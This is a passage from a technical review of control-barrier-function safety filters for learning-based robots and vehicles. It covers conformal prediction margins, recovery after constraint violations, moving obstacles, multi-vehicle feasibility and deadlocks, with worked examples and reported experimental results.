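A filter can also adjust its margin according to how often it has been wrong. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on *conformal prediction*, which records past prediction errors and uses, say, their 95th percentile as the margin. The errors don't have to be normally distributed, but past and future errors must be interchangeable, and a change in the dynamics violates this requirement.

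The adaptive version moves the percentile after every step. Let $\alpha$ be the intended error rate, $\alpha_t$ the rate currently used to choose the percentile, and $e_t$ equal to 1 if the last prediction missed and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-e_t).$$

With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\lambda=0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095 and a correct prediction raises it by 0.0005. These changes balance when one prediction in 20 misses, so the long-run error rate is 5 percent however the system changes. Suppose the filter in the example used this rule and had recorded 1,000 small errors when $d$ jumped. Its margin would grow to 0.1 after five misses in a row, whereas the mean took 800 steps.

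Zhou and colleagues put such a margin into a discrete-time barrier constraint. They consider large fixed bounds too conservative, so they estimate the upper and lower limits of the error separately and let them vary with the state. This keeps a large error in a harmless direction from making the filter more restrictive than necessary. They test the method in simulation.

The 5 percent miss rate is an average over a long run, so the misses can all come right after a change, when they are most dangerous. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) therefore warns that adaptive conformal prediction generally fails to give probabilistic guarantees for control. Its method calculates the largest shift in the data that a policy update can cause, and uses that to carry a guarantee over from the old policy to the new one. This covers changes caused by the controller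 itself, but not changes in the physical system, such as a worn brake.

### Returning to safety after a violation

Before Cheng and colleagues published their filter, Ohnishi, Wang and colleagues (2018) addressed changing dynamics in *Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation*. They consider violations inevitable when the dynamics change unexpectedly, so they promise only that the machine will return to the safe set after leaving it.

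Outside the safe set, the barrier condition requires the violation to shrink in every step. This brings the machine back only if the model predicts well, so the model has to be corrected quickly too. Ohnishi and colleagues correct it after every step by moving its parameters part of the way toward values that fit the latest measurement. In the one-dimensional example, this is the same update as the disturbance observer's. With a step size of 0.6, a value they use in a simulation, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.06, 0.084 and 0.094. If the filter keeps its reserve of 0.02 and the policy keeps pushing outward, the state goes from 0.95 to 1.055, 1.048, 1.020 and 0.996, so the violation lasts three steps. The disadvantage is that the estimate also moves 60 percent of the way toward every noisy measurement.

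For the proof, Ohnishi and colleagues combine the machine's state and the model's parameters into one state. They show that the depth of the violation plus a multiple of the squared parameter error never increases. How far the machine can move outside the safe set therefore depends on how wrong the model was when the dynamics changed. If the model also keeps making noticeable errors until the machine is safe and the parameters fit, the combined state converges to the set where both are true, although the theorem does not bound how long this takes.

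Two of the theorem's seven assumptions matter here. The first is that, under the current model, some action always satisfies the barrier condition with a small margin, which Ohnishi and colleagues call somewhat restrictive. The second is that one set of parameters fits all the data. This can hold for data collected after a single jump in the dynamics, but it fails if the dynamics keep changing. The theorem therefore covers recovery during a stationary period after a change, and Ohnishi and colleagues leave continual change to future work.

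Ohnishi and colleagues tested recovery on a simulated quadrotor that moves only up and down and has to stay within 3 units of a central height. After 1,000 steps of random flight, they made its thrust five times as strong. With the fast update, the quadrotor settled inside the safe set. With a GP, it seemed to approach the set only slowly over the following 9,000 steps, or three minutes. The paper describes no way for this GP to forget old data, so the comparison is better evidence that keeping old data slows recovery than that GPs in general adapt poorly. Ohnishi and colleagues suggest forgetting factors as a remedy.

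### The brushbot

The physical test used a brushbot, a small robot that moves by vibrating two brushes with two motors. Its motion depends on the floor and the condition of the brushes, and there was no simulator for it. The robot had to learn to drive to the centre of a square 2.4 units wide. It started without data or a nominal model, and a motion-capture system measured its position and heading every 0.3 seconds.

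The brushbot can only drive forward, so a barrier on position alone could leave it facing the edge with no safe way to turn. Ohnishi and colleagues made the margin depend on heading as well, which forces the robot to turn inward before it reaches the edge. This reduced deadlocks, but when the robot still got stuck, the program turned it inward and deliberately violated the barrier condition.

During five minutes (1,000 steps) of random exploration, the robot stayed in the area most of the time. It left several times but came back before going far. Using the learned policy, the robot then reached the centre within 16 steps. The researchers pushed it away six times to see whether it would return, and they judged that it had learned the behavior well.

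This result is useful because it comes from hardware, but it is weak evidence about changing dynamics. The model was poor at the start and the brushes may have changed during the experiment, and either could have caused the violations. The researchers plotted the barrier values but didn't count the violations, and they deliberately changed the dynamics only in the simulation.

Tomashevskiy's survey groups this work with "passive" methods, which stay safe by keeping to familiar conditions. The label fits badly because the brushbot's model kept adapting throughout exploration. But Tomashevskiy rightly objects that passive methods offer no protection if a change affects every state.

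### Learning a sequence of changing tasks

If conditions can return, a program should also remember what it learned about them. *Safe continual reinforcement learning* combines this aim with safety constraints. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, compared eight algorithms on three simulated tasks:

- A two-legged "cheetah" has to run as fast as possible without exceeding 3.21 metres per second. Every million steps it loses a leg or gets it back.
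- A four-legged "ant" has a limit of 2.62 metres per second and loses two legs at a time.
- A robot arm has to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug that stands in the way. The task changes every two million steps, and the sequence runs twice.

Each step above the speed limit adds 1 to the cost, and tilting the mug adds the tilt in degrees. These are soft constraints on the average cost. The program receives a signal when a task changes. The table gives the average total cost per task over five random seeds.

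| Algorithm | Designed for | Cheetah | Ant | Arm | Arm tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward only | 7,368 | 9,181 | 112,210 | 89% |
| CPO | Safety | 496 | 886 | 68,818 | 85% |
| PPO-Lag | Safety | 831 | 1,010 | 55,758 | 12% |
| CPPO-PID | Safety | 577 | 801 | 18,057 | 1% |
| PPO+EWC | Memory | 6,423 | 11,062 | 130,253 | 88% |
| Experience replay | Memory | 667 | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | Both | 393 | 312 | 25,014 | 14% |
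| CF-EWC | Both | 6,294 | 11,209 | 126,259 | 79% |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to network weights that were important for earlier tasks. Coursey and colleagues propose two variants, Safe EWC and CF-EWC. Safe EWC also subtracts five times the cost from the reward. CF-EWC protects weights less if they were associated with high costs, which hardly improved safety. Experience replay, which reuses stored data from earlier tasks, had a low cost on the cheetah mainly because the agent never learned to run well, and the method ran out of memory on the other two tasks.

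Safe EWC had the lowest cost on the cheetah, but its standard deviation was 452, so its lead over CPO could be due to chance. Its lead on the ant is much clearer. On the arm, the algorithms that rarely tipped the mug also rarely completed the task.

The results at task changes are more relevant to safety filters. CPO's cost rose sharply when the arm switched from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task returned later, even though the rule about the mug had not changed. The policy had evidently lost some of its careful behavior while learning something else.

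None of the eight algorithms uses a barrier function. Coursey and colleagues mention one earlier method for mobile robots that does, but consider its tests limited. A filter would store the rule about the mug outside the policy network, where learning a new task can't erase it. Its model of the arm would also remain valid, because only the objects and goals change. The cheetah is a harder case because losing a leg would immediately make the filter's model wrong. Coursey and colleagues leave constraints that a program must never violate as an open problem.

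### Merging into changing traffic

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tested a safety layer called LILAC+ on a simulated car merging onto a highway. Other cars move in every condition, but in the *stationary* condition the traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers, and the sensor noise stay fixed. In the *seen* condition these factors change in ways that also occurred in training, and in the *unseen* condition they include changes that did not.

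LILAC+ forecasts traffic conditions and adjusts its constraints in three ways. It requires larger gaps when the forecast is for denser or more aggressive traffic. It tightens the constraints further if conditions are likely to change faster than it has recently adapted. It also spreads what remains of the safety budget, the total cost allowed for the run, over the remaining steps, and allows less per step when the predicted risk is high. LILAC+ replaces any action that breaks one of these limits.

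The main table covers the strongest changes. It counts the time steps with a violation, averaged over 30 runs from 10 seeds.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints removed 97 percent of the violations. Adapting them removed two thirds of the remaining violations and lowered the reward by another 8 percent. The paper compares stationary, seen and unseen conditions by showing trends in figures and gives no violation counts for them in its tables, so we can't tell from the numbers above how much worse an unfamiliar change is than a familiar one.

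The baselines included no barrier-function method. LILAC+ also had the advantage of reading current traffic conditions directly from the simulator, which a real car could not do. It forecasts that conditions will probably stay the same unless recent data suggest otherwise, so sudden changes are the hardest to anticipate. Tomashevskiy states that the safety properties can fail if the forecast is wrong, if a change lies outside what the predictor can represent, or if no safe action exists.

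Related studies have widened the tests. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a change in traffic conditions changes the dynamics, so the same action in the same situation can lead to a different next state. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a safety controller with ordinary reinforcement learning in four driving environments. Its measure of dangerous proximity fell from 1 to between 0.02 and 0.04 in merging, highway driving and racing, but only to 0.30 at an intersection. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, reports substantially fewer collisions even when conditions changed more strongly than in training. The method also generally remained effective on road layouts not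 used in training.

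## When obstacles move

A street full of pedestrians is a stationary environment if the pedestrians always follow the same rules. A safety filter can still fail there because it rarely includes those rules and must estimate where each person will be a moment later.

### The obstacle's own motion

Let $p$ be the position of a robot, $o$ the position of an obstacle, and $r$ the smallest distance allowed between them. A simple barrier function is

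$$h=\|p-o\|^2-r^2.$$

If the robot moves with velocity $v$ and the obstacle with velocity $w$, the margin changes at the rate

$$\dot h=2(p-o)^\top v-2(p-o)^\top w.$$

The robot controls only the part with $v$, so the barrier condition $\dot h\ge-\alpha(h)$ becomes

$$2(p-o)^\top v\ \ge\ -\alpha(h)+2(p-o)^\top w.$$

The last term is zero for a static obstacle. It is positive for an approaching one, which leaves the robot fewer allowed actions. The filter must measure or predict $w$. In discrete time it always needs a prediction, because the next value of $h$ depends on where the obstacle will be after the step.

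Suppose the robot and the obstacle are 2 metres apart, with $r=1$ metre and $\alpha(h)=h$. Then $h$ is 3 and falls at 4 times the speed at which the two approach each other, so the distance may shrink at up to 0.75 metres per second. A filter designed for a static obstacle lets the robot approach at that speed. But if the obstacle is approaching at 1.5 metres per second, the robot must retreat at 0.75 metres per second. If it instead keeps approaching as fast as the static filter allows, it comes within 1 metre of the obstacle after about half a second.

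A robot that can't retreat at 0.75 metres per second has no safe action under this barrier. The required speed rises as the obstacle gets closer, up to the full 1.5 metres per second at 1 metre. A stationary robot satisfies the condition only while the obstacle is more than 3.3 metres away.

In such a case, the robot can still avoid a collision if the obstacle keeps going straight. Moving sideways at 0.87 metres per second is enough to stay 1 metre clear of it. But a sideways step doesn't change the distance at first, so it doesn't help satisfy this barrier's condition.

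### Barriers that include relative velocity

A *collision cone* barrier takes account of where the two paths lead. Let $D$ be the distance between the centres, $\dot D$ the rate at which it changes, $V$ the relative speed, and $d=\sqrt{D^2-r^2}$. The barrier is

$$h=D\dot D+dV,$$

which is at least zero exactly when the robot and the obstacle would miss each other if both kept their velocities. The sideways step at 0.87 metres per second gives $h=0$, so it is just allowed. The drawback is that the cone ignores how far away the obstacle is. It forbids a robot to head straight for an obstacle even at a crawl from 100 metres away.

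Park, Kim and Panagou (2025), in *Beyond Collision Cones*, propose a *dynamic parabolic* barrier that removes this restriction:

$$h=\dot D+k_\lambda\frac{d}{V}V_\perp^2+k_\mu d.$$

Here $V_\perp$ is the sideways part of the relative velocity, and $k_\lambda$ and $k_\mu$ are positive constants. In a plot of the relative velocity, the boundary of the safe set is a parabola whose position and curvature change with distance and speed. The last term lets the robot approach the obstacle directly if it slows down as it gets near. With $k_\mu=0.5$, for example, the robot and obstacle may close in at 5 metres per second when they are 10 metres apart and at 0.87 when they are 2 metres apart. With $k_\lambda=1$ as well, the robot in the example has to move sideways at only 0.79 metres per second, since it can still speed up later.

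Park, Kim and Panagou prove that this is a valid control barrier function for a simple model of a car with limited acceleration and steering, provided that suitable constants exist. The proof covers one obstacle moving in a straight line at constant speed. It assumes that the car knows the obstacle's position and velocity exactly and keeps moving forward at some minimum speed. It also assumes that the centres stay more than $r$ apart by some margin, 5 percent in the simulations. The barrier doesn't enforce this margin, because it still lets the car and obstacle approach each other slowly at that distance.

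In simulations with one obstacle, the robot reached its goal in every trial, whether it used the parabolic barrier or the collision cone. With ten obstacles, it still reached its goal every time using the parabolic barrier, but overlapping collision cones often left it with no allowed action.

A person who changes speed violates the constant-velocity assumption. If the robot approaches a standing person at 0.8 metres per second from 2 metres away, the constants above give $h = 0.07$, so the robot is just inside the safe set. If the person then steps toward it at 1.5 metres per second, $h$ immediately drops to about $-1.4$. Including velocity makes the barrier less restrictive, but it also lets a single step by the person put the robot outside the safe set before the filter can respond.

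### Worst-case assumptions in road traffic

A filter can guard against the worst an obstacle could do instead of predicting what it will do. *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022) takes this approach on highways, where traffic rules and braking limits restrict what other vehicles can do.

Wang objects that Cheng and colleagues assumed a ready-made safe set with only one constraint, and that they tested their method only on the pendulum and the line of cars, where the other vehicles' accelerations were known apart from noise. Each test in fact had two constraints, but the objection about the other cars is fair, since a real car would not know the rules other drivers follow.

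For a car driving at speed $v$ behind another at speed $v_{lead}$, with a gap of $\Delta s$, Wang's barrier is

$$h=\Delta s-\frac{v^2-v_{lead}^2}{2b},$$

where $b$ is the strongest braking of both cars. At 30 metres per second behind a car doing 25, with $b=5$, the gap must be at least 27.5 metres. If the car in front brakes fully and the car behind does the same, $h$ stays constant, so a safe action exists even in the worst case. This depends on equal brakes and an instant reaction. A delay of 0.3 seconds would add 9 metres to the required gap.

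Other constraints cover the car behind, vehicles that merge illegally, lane and road edges, the speed limit and tyre grip. Wang concedes that the bound on sideways motion is not formally correct, because the worst case is hard to calculate.

An illegal cut-in can make the QP infeasible. The filter then relaxes the constraint for the car behind, which still prevents a collision but no longer enforces the full safe distance. If the car is already violating a constraint, the filter normally requires a return to safety within one 0.04-second step. If that is impossible, it searches for the fastest feasible return.

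The experiments used 3,000 scenarios from recordings of German highways, with 30 percent reserved for testing. They also used a traffic simulator in which other cars react. Some agents also received a penalty each time the filter corrected them.

| Agent | Recorded traffic: collisions | Recorded traffic: goal reached | Reacting traffic: collisions | Reacting traffic: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
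| No filter | 3.07% | 83.4% | 0.89% | 88.0% |
| Filter | 0% | 93.2% | 0% | 68.8% |
| Filter and penalty | 0% | 88.1% | 0% | 82.4% |
| Filter, removed after training | 29.27% | 47.7% | 4.49% | 35.3% |
| Filter and penalty, filter removed | 4.33% | 90.0% | 0.77% | 81.8% |

With the filter, the car had no accidents during training, while the unfiltered agent still collided in about 5 percent of episodes after its learning had levelled off. The filtered car also had no collisions in roughly 900 recorded test scenarios, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3 percent.

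Recorded cars follow their recorded paths whatever the controlled car does, so tests with them can't show how drivers respond to it. In traffic that reacts, the agent with the filter but without the penalty reached its goal 19 percentage points less often than the unfiltered agent. The abstract's statement that the filtered agent reaches the goal as often as the unfiltered one therefore holds only for recorded traffic.

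### Bounds from past forecast errors

Pedestrians have no braking distance or lane to limit them, so the region they could reach in the worst case soon covers the whole path. Conformal prediction, which sets the margin from past errors, can give a smaller region. Suppose a program has forecast 99 earlier walks and recorded how far off it was each time. If the next walk comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. A circle around the forecast position, with the 90th smallest recorded error as its radius, therefore contains the person with at least 90 percent probability.

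*Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) draws such circles around forecasts for the next 0.7 seconds. Its filter is a neural network trained to follow an existing policy's path while staying outside the circles. Training discourages entering the circles only through penalties, so the filter's path may still enter one.

In 1,000 simulated runs among four other agents, collisions fell from 49 to 10, and runs that timed out fell from 14 to 8. The average time to the goal rose from 7.5 to 8.3 seconds, compared with about 10 seconds for a version with circles based on normally distributed errors. The filter protected the policy only after training.

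A guarantee against rare failures requires a lot of data. Strawn and colleagues aim for 99 percent confidence over 80 steps, and their algorithm divides the 1 percent risk equally, allowing 0.0125 percent per step. With 1,000 recorded trajectories, their formula selects the 1,001st smallest error, which is defined as infinite. They would need at least 7,999 trajectories to get a finite circle. In the experiment, they must have used a looser rule or counted several moments of each trajectory separately.

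### People who react to the robot

The forecast errors during use have to resemble the recorded ones, so Strawn and colleagues assume that the robot's actions don't affect how others move. The agents in their simulator did react to each other, so the team compared forecast errors at different distances between agents and found almost no difference except at the largest distances. This supports the assumption for that simulator, but a robot that drives more boldly than before could still change how people walk.

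In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulate a pedestrian who steps away from an approaching car, although the forecaster predicts a straight walk. The circles around the predicted positions were supposed to contain the pedestrian for the whole walk with a probability of 90 percent. When the researchers set the radius once, from walks without interaction, the circles almost never did. The radius was about 0.54 metres, but about 0.78 was needed. This pedestrian moves away from the car, so leaving the circle need not lead to a collision. Someone who hurries across in front of the car would be in more danger.

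Recording new walks after each change of policy is not enough, because those walks show reactions to the old policy. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add a margin for the change itself. Let $q$ be the error observed under the current policy and $r$ the current radius. They assume that changing the radius by one metre, and replanning the robot's path accordingly, moves the other agents by at most $\kappa$ metres. If $q$ is smaller than $r$, the new radius has to cover $q+\kappa(r-r_{new})$, which gives

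$$r_{new}=\frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa}.$$

In a test with six simulated quadcopters, the controlled quadcopter used a quadratic program with a discrete-time barrier condition for each of the other five. The starting radius was 8 metres, the observed error was about 1.31, and $\kappa$ was 0.6. The first update therefore reduced the radius to 3.82 metres, and after five updates it was close to 1 metre.

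With this rule, each new policy is safe in at least 90 percent of episodes, with 95 percent confidence in the recorded data. The guarantee requires a safe starting radius and a correct limit on how strongly others react, which is hard to know for real people. In the quadcopter test, the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves, and none of the methods had a collision, so the test doesn't show that the extra margin is necessary.

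### Whether stopping is safe

A robot with no good way forward can brake as a backup policy. Hu (2026), in *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation*, shows how much the safety of this policy depends on whether others yield to a stopped robot. If they do, the robot is safe as soon as it has stopped. Otherwise, a backup plan has to end in a refuge outside the traffic.

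The filter must keep the robot clear of every place an obstacle might reach before the plan ends. If an obstacle can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, that region extends by t²/2 metres after t seconds. It grows by 0.77 metres in the 1.24 seconds that Hu's simulated quadcopter needs to stop. Over the full planning horizon of 2.19 seconds, it grows by 2.4 metres, which is about the width of the test corridors (2 to 3 metres).

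In a crowd that yields, an unfiltered policy reached its goal in 95.5 percent of trials but had 39 collisions. A filter that assumed worst-case acceleration by the obstacles prevented all the collisions but lowered the success rate to 83.1 percent. Hu's filter adjusts the acceleration limit to recent errors, as adaptive conformal prediction does. With this filter, the policy reached its goal in 95.6 percent of trials and had no collisions. The filter keeps separate limits for slow and fast obstacles because a person standing still can start moving suddenly. When the two groups shared one limit, it was too low for 59 percent of the predictions for slow obstacles.

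Traffic that doesn't yield is much harder. With the worst-case filter, the quadcopter completed less than 1 percent of those trials. With the adjusted limits and a learned backup policy that could steer into a refuge, it completed 75.7 percent and had no collisions. Without a filter, it completed about as many but collided 137 times. A plain barrier filter without a backup plan was tested only with obstacles that yield, and it had 1 to 297 collisions depending on the scene.

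These filters protect a trained policy during deployment. Hu describes the absence of collisions as a statistical outcome, not an unconditional guarantee, and the details support that. When traffic didn't yield, an obstacle left its predicted region in 17 percent of the plans. This rarely mattered, because the filter replaced most plans within about a fiftieth of a second, long before the quadcopter reached the part where the prediction failed.

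### A filter that uses only a camera

All of these filters receive the positions of obstacles, and most also receive their velocities. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to filter actions using three recent images from an ordinary camera, the robot's speed and the proposed action. The network learned by imitating a *teacher*, a QP filter that used the dynamic parabolic barrier and had access to positions from a photorealistic simulator.

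The teacher could use a person's position only if the person was visible in one of the three images, since the network could hardly imitate reactions to someone it couldn't see. The teacher then extrapolated the position from the last sighting. Because the person's velocity might be outdated, it also subtracted a safety margin from $h$. The margin assumed larger errors along the person's direction of travel than across it. Yoo and colleagues don't claim a probability of safety for this margin.

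The tests covered three navigation policies in three places, with 900 trials per filter in simulation and, on a real wheeled robot, 90 trials with the network and 90 without it. Five people who did not appear in the training data walked around the real robot.

| Filter | Simulation: no collision | Simulation: goal reached | Real robot: no collision | Real robot: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
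| None | 53.0% | 48.9% | 43% | 41% |
| Camera-only network | 86.1% | 74.0% | 79% | 69% |
| Teacher | 91.5% | 76.8% | – | – |

The real robot hit a person in 10 of the 90 filtered trials, compared with 29 without the filter, which is still far too many collisions for a robot among people. The network has no safety guarantee of its own, and even its teacher collided in 8.5 percent of simulated trials. Removing the velocity margin raised the network's rate of collisions with people in simulation from 10.8 to 15.3 percent.

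The filter protected the navigation policies only when they were in use. Half of the network's training episodes ran without the filter, though any collisions happened only in the simulator. The network also needs a new reconstruction and new training for each place.

### DODGER

*DODGER* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the dynamic parabolic barrier only as a training signal. CBF-RL, whose reported tests were in static scenes, executes filtered actions during training. DODGER instead executes the policy's own actions, even unsafe ones, so that the policy experiences their consequences. Because it also uses no filter after training, it does not guarantee safety during learning or in use.

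At each training step, a quadratic program finds the action closest to the policy's own that satisfies the barrier conditions for up to ten nearby obstacles. The reward falls as the policy's action gets further from this reference action, as in CBF-RL. Violating a barrier condition also reduces the positive rewards at that step and later ones by up to a quarter, but penalties for events such as collisions keep their full size. The critic therefore estimates future rewards and future penalties separately.

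The QP had a solution without slack in 99.6 percent of cases and used slack in the rest, so the conditions rarely conflicted. The figure doesn't measure how often the robot was safe, because the robot didn't carry out the reference actions.

The simplest test used a Dubins car, a simulated car that drives at a constant 1 metre per second and can only steer. It had to avoid a stationary circle with a radius of 0.5 metres. For such a small system, a computer can calculate the region of states from which a violation of the barrier is unavoidable. Park, Lee and colleagues compared this region with the states that the critic rated as dangerous. Over five seeds, DODGER's critic rated 94.7 percent of the region as dangerous, compared with 71.2 percent for CBF-RL. The states it wrongly rated as dangerous equalled 8.9 percent of the region's size, compared with 18.5 percent for CBF-RL. This supports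 the idea that a program learns more about danger by experiencing it, but the comparison measured the critic's ratings, not the number of crashes, and the obstacle did not move.

In the main simulation, a humanoid robot had to walk to a goal among 20 moving obstacles. DODGER chose the robot's speed and direction ten times a second, and a separate walking controller moved the joints. Training counted as complete when the success rate averaged at least 95 percent over three evaluations. The comparison included CBF-RL and a variant that penalizes only the most critical obstacle instead of summing the penalties for all of them.

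| Method | Steps to 95%, obstacles up to 0.6 m/s | Steps to 95%, obstacles up to 0.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| DODGER | 114 million | 536 million |
| CBF-RL, most critical obstacle | 277 million | Not within 1,200 million (88.5%) |
| CBF-RL, all obstacles | Not within 600 million (72.3%) | Not within 1,200 million (0.4%) |

The variant's much better results show that part of CBF-RL's difficulty came from adding up penalties, not from filtering. The paper gives only one result per method here, without a spread over seeds. Leaving out the filter also risks more collisions during training, but the paper doesn't report how many happened.

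The choice of barrier also mattered. With the collision cone, DODGER succeeded in only 23 percent of episodes and timed out in 76 percent. A higher-order barrier on distance worked and took 166 million steps, but the policy commanded nearly the fastest possible turn 87 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the parabolic barrier. When a robot moves straight toward or away from an obstacle, turning has no immediate effect on the distance condition, so the condition gives the policy little guidance on which way to turn.

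Park, Lee and colleagues then ran the policy on a real Unitree G1 humanoid among five walking people, using a laser scanner to detect them. In the run they describe, the robot reached its goal without a collision, but the lowest barrier value fell below zero on three occasions. On one, the scanner had merged two people into a single obstacle, and the software wrongly treated a change in the obstacle's estimated size as movement. On another, a person was measured walking at 0.9 metres per second, faster than any obstacle in training. Later, after the scanner had separated the two people, one who was almost standing still appeared to be approaching. The estimated outlines of the robot and the people never touched, but one successful run is too little evidence to estimate the collision rate.

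## When many obstacles restrict the action at once

In a cluttered space, the filter has one barrier constraint for each nearby obstacle, and the action must satisfy all of them. Even valid barriers can conflict, because an action that satisfies one constraint may violate another.

### A car between two others

Suppose a car drives at 20 metres per second behind a car doing 15 and ahead of a car doing 25. It can't change lanes, it can brake or accelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared, and the other two cars hold their speeds. A sensible margin for each neighbor is the gap $D$ minus the distance lost while the middle car matches that neighbor's speed:

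$$h_{front}=D_{front}-\frac{(v-v_{front})^2}{10}, \qquad h_{rear}=D_{rear}-\frac{(v_{rear}-v)^2}{10}.$$

If both gaps are 8.5 metres, both margins are 6. With $\alpha(h)=0.5h$, the condition for the car ahead requires an acceleration of $-2$ or lower, and the condition for the car behind requires $+2$ or higher. The car could easily satisfy either condition alone, but no acceleration satisfies both.

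Better brakes would not prevent a crash, because the 17 metres of free road between the outer cars shrinks by 10 metres every second whatever the middle car does. Each barrier is valid on its own, but the overlap of their safe sets contains states in which a crash is already unavoidable.

Adding slack makes the QP solvable, but the constraints still conflict. If each constraint has its own slack variable with the same linear penalty, every acceleration from $-2$ to $+2$ needs the same total slack. The filter then picks the acceleration closest to the policy's proposal, so an untrained policy determines which car gets hit. Wang's highway filter fixes the choice in advance by relaxing the constraint for the car behind.

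### Recursive feasibility

A filter is *recursively feasible* if applying the action from its QP always leads to a state where the next QP has a solution. Filters with ordinary barrier conditions often lack this property because those conditions constrain only the next step. For example, a barrier on distance alone can let a car get so close to a stopped vehicle that even full braking cannot prevent a collision.

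*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, from November 2026, builds recursive feasibility into a filter for cars that share their positions and routes. For each pair of vehicles and each lane edge, the filter calculates a margin $B$. This is the smallest clearance that would occur if every vehicle braked fully along its route until all had stopped. The condition is

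$$B(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\lambda)B(s_t),$$

where $\lambda$ is the decay rate. Full braking is the backup policy here. It satisfies every condition at once, so the constraints can't conflict as long as the vehicles start from a state with no negative margins.

In the three-car example, the cars would need 22.5, 40 and 62.5 metres to stop if they braked at 5 metres per second squared. The gaps would therefore have to be at least 17.5 and 22.5 metres. If the rear car also had the filter, the filter would have slowed it long before both gaps reached 8.5 metres. The proof assumes that all vehicles cooperate and communicate without delay, and it covers only the instants at which the controllers act.

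Each vehicle computes its own action, and each pair of vehicles divides the margin it may use up. The vehicle approaching the other gets the larger share. With up to 50 vehicles, the calculation took 8 milliseconds or less on average. Solving for all vehicles together took longer than the 100-millisecond control step with 20 or more vehicles.

The earlier comparison of filters on unsafe policies shows how much the look-ahead matters. The vehicles had 1.39 collisions per kilometre without a filter and between 0.25 and 1.22 with five one-step filters. Every collision under a one-step filter came after a step with an infeasible QP. The rate was 0.61 with exact vehicle shapes and a one-step look-ahead, and zero with cruder shapes and the full look-ahead.

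Replacing any rejected action with full braking also prevented all collisions, but vehicles then braked fully 66 times per 1,000 vehicle steps, compared with 3 times with the new filter.

The filter also prevented collisions during further training on a new or familiar map. The policies had originally been trained without it and had collided in the simulator. None of the 20 further training runs with the filter had a collision, whereas training without a filter averaged 2.29 collisions per kilometre. When the filter was removed after this training, the policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre, down from 0.89 without the filter beforehand.

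In a final test, simulated vehicles replaced 1,264 human drivers recorded at a German roundabout. The simulated vehicles drove 115 kilometres without a collision and cut the median travel time from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. The researchers left out periods with pedestrians or cyclists, who don't cooperate with a filter. The simulator also uses the same equations of motion as the proof, so the absence of collisions confirms that the software works but is weak evidence of safety on real roads.

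### Deadlock

A guaranteed safe action may be to stand still. Suppose a robot can set its velocity directly, and its policy always proposes a velocity equal to the vector from the robot to the goal. A round obstacle of radius 1 metre is centred at the origin. The robot approaches from the left, and the goal is directly behind the obstacle, at $(3,0)$.

With $h=\|p\|^2-1$, where $p$ is the robot's position, the barrier condition at the boundary is $2p^\top v\ge0$. At $p=(-1,0)$, the policy outputs the velocity $(4,0)$, which points straight into the obstacle. The closest allowed velocity is zero, so the filter's correction is $(-4,0)$ and the robot stops. The same thing happens at the next step, so the robot stays safe but never reaches its goal. This is called a *deadlock*.

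A tiny disturbance is enough to free this robot. If it is at an angle $\varphi$ from the line through the goal and the obstacle's centre, part of the proposed velocity points sideways, and the filter does not change that part. The robot then slides around the boundary at $\dot\varphi=3\sin\varphi$. Starting from a thousandth of a radian, it takes about 2.5 seconds to get a quarter of the way around, so random exploration would quickly end the deadlock.

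A flat wall is worse because the sideways part of the velocity now carries the robot toward the point on the wall closest to the goal, where it stops. If something pushes it aside, it slides back. With this policy, a resting point attracts the robot whenever the obstacle's surface is flatter there than a circle centered on the goal that passes through the same point.

Two round posts can also form such a trap. If they are too close together for the robot to pass, the robot slides along either post into the notch between them and stays there. So clutter can create attracting deadlocks even if every obstacle is round.

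In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) studied this problem for QPs that combine a barrier with a *control Lyapunov function*, which measures the distance to the goal and should keep falling. They proved that such a QP can create unwanted resting points, particularly on the boundary of the unsafe set, and derived the conditions under which these points attract nearby states. This can happen even in a linear system with one convex obstacle. They also proposed an extended QP that avoids unwanted resting points on the boundary.

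*On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all the resting points for a wider class of systems and proposes another modified QP. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024) continues the work on when those points are stable.

A learned policy can also avoid deadlocks by proposing a detour, but action aliasing makes this harder to learn. During training, the policy has to try sideways moves whose reward may arrive only many steps later if the wall is long. Kushwaha and Biron list deadlock as an open problem for filters that treat the barrier as a hard constraint.

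### Obstacles known only from sensors

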